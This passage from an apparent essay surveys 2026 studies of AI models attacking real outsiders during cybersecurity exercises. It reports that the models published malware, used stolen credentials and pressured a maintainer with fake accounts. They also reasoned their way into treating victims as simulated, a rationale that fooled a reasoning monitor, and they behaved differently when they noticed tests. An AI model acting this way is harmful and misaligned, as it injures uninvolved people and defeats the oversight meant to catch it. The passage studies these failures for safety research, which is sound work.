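A more serious problem is that consistent answers may have little to do with conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for checking, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had found some connection: when answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked their highest-valued outcome more than 60% of the time. But this tested only what the models said, and they gave up nothing by choosing one answer over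 another.

For the same reason, the exchange rates don't provide the weight that the threshold calculation needs. They mostly compare some people's lives with other people's, not with the model's own aims. The formula also infers the strength of a preference from how consistently the model's answers favor one outcome, so a weak preference can look strong if it appears in every answer.

The shape of the curve would matter if it described real concern, because an AI that valued lives logarithmically would go to great lengths to save a few people and make little further effort to save the rest.

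### Attacks on real outsiders

Two investigations in 2026 examined what models had done to real people and companies during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents. The instructions for each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and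 attacked it. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it concluded they were real, though it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Making the signs clearer in the transcript led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

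The other case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

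These attacks were less incidental than clearing a forest, because Mythos 5 was trying to use the maintainer's project to reach its goal. In that respect, the maintainer was more like a hunted animal. But the model did not appear to aim to hurt anyone, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in its own incidents.

### What the model said and what it did

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They recreated the situation in a simulation. During long tasks, a model often works from a written summary of its earlier progress, so the team edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 statements and clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue in some runs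 and asked it about the attack in others.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition therefore affected its conduct far more than identifying the victim as real.

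Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Weak concern protects people only if the agent acts on it while pursuing its other aims. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In other cases, the model considered the danger and then found a reason to dismiss it. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes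 treated the correct year on its computer's clock, 2026, as evidence of a simulation.

A more powerful AI could make a similar mistake even if it wasn't indifferent to humans and wanted them to survive. It might conclude too readily that a region was empty or that its inhabitants could move in time. Such errors can also be hard to catch. Anthropic found that one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

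Another possible explanation for the gap is that Mythos 5 judged the harm correctly but gave it less weight than finishing the exercise. A model can say that an attack would harm someone without saying that it would refrain. Mythos 5 had found no other promising route, so sparing the maintainer could have meant giving up almost everything it was working towards in that run. Weak concern would not be enough to stop an attack in that situation, even if the model acted on it faithfully. The experiment shows that the model's answers were a poor guide to its conduct, but it doesn't show whether its concern was too weak or didn't influence the decision.

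The causes are also uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training progressed, and more training on good conduct reduced them. Both points bear on whether training produces kindness, because a developer who rewards kind answers could end up with a system that is kind mostly in its answers.

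### Better scores and what they leave open

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
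| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models attacked far less often after Mythos 5, while each OpenAI model tested attacked more often than the one before. But the rates depend on the test. When Anthropic recreated its incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted similarly about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

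A model that recognizes a simulation may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still count such attacks as important evidence, because the models in the real incidents had also written that their victims were simulated.

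A model that recognizes a test of its conduct can instead behave better than it otherwise would. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates could therefore come from greater concern for outsiders, noticing the test, or both. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the lower rates are weak evidence of how a model would treat outsiders if it knew that nobody was testing it.

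The tests also can't show the settled preferences of a much more capable system. Present models' choices change with the wording of a question, the role they are playing and whether they are in the middle of a task, so they may have no settled preferences. A more capable system might become consistent, either by acting as its answers imply or by no longer giving those answers.

Even a perfect score can be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its main stated reason for stopping was a practical obstacle, such as having no way to create an account. Opus 5 usually stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the exercise. A more capable model could get past many such practical obstacles, and outsiders' safety would then depend on the model having a reason like Opus 5's to stop.
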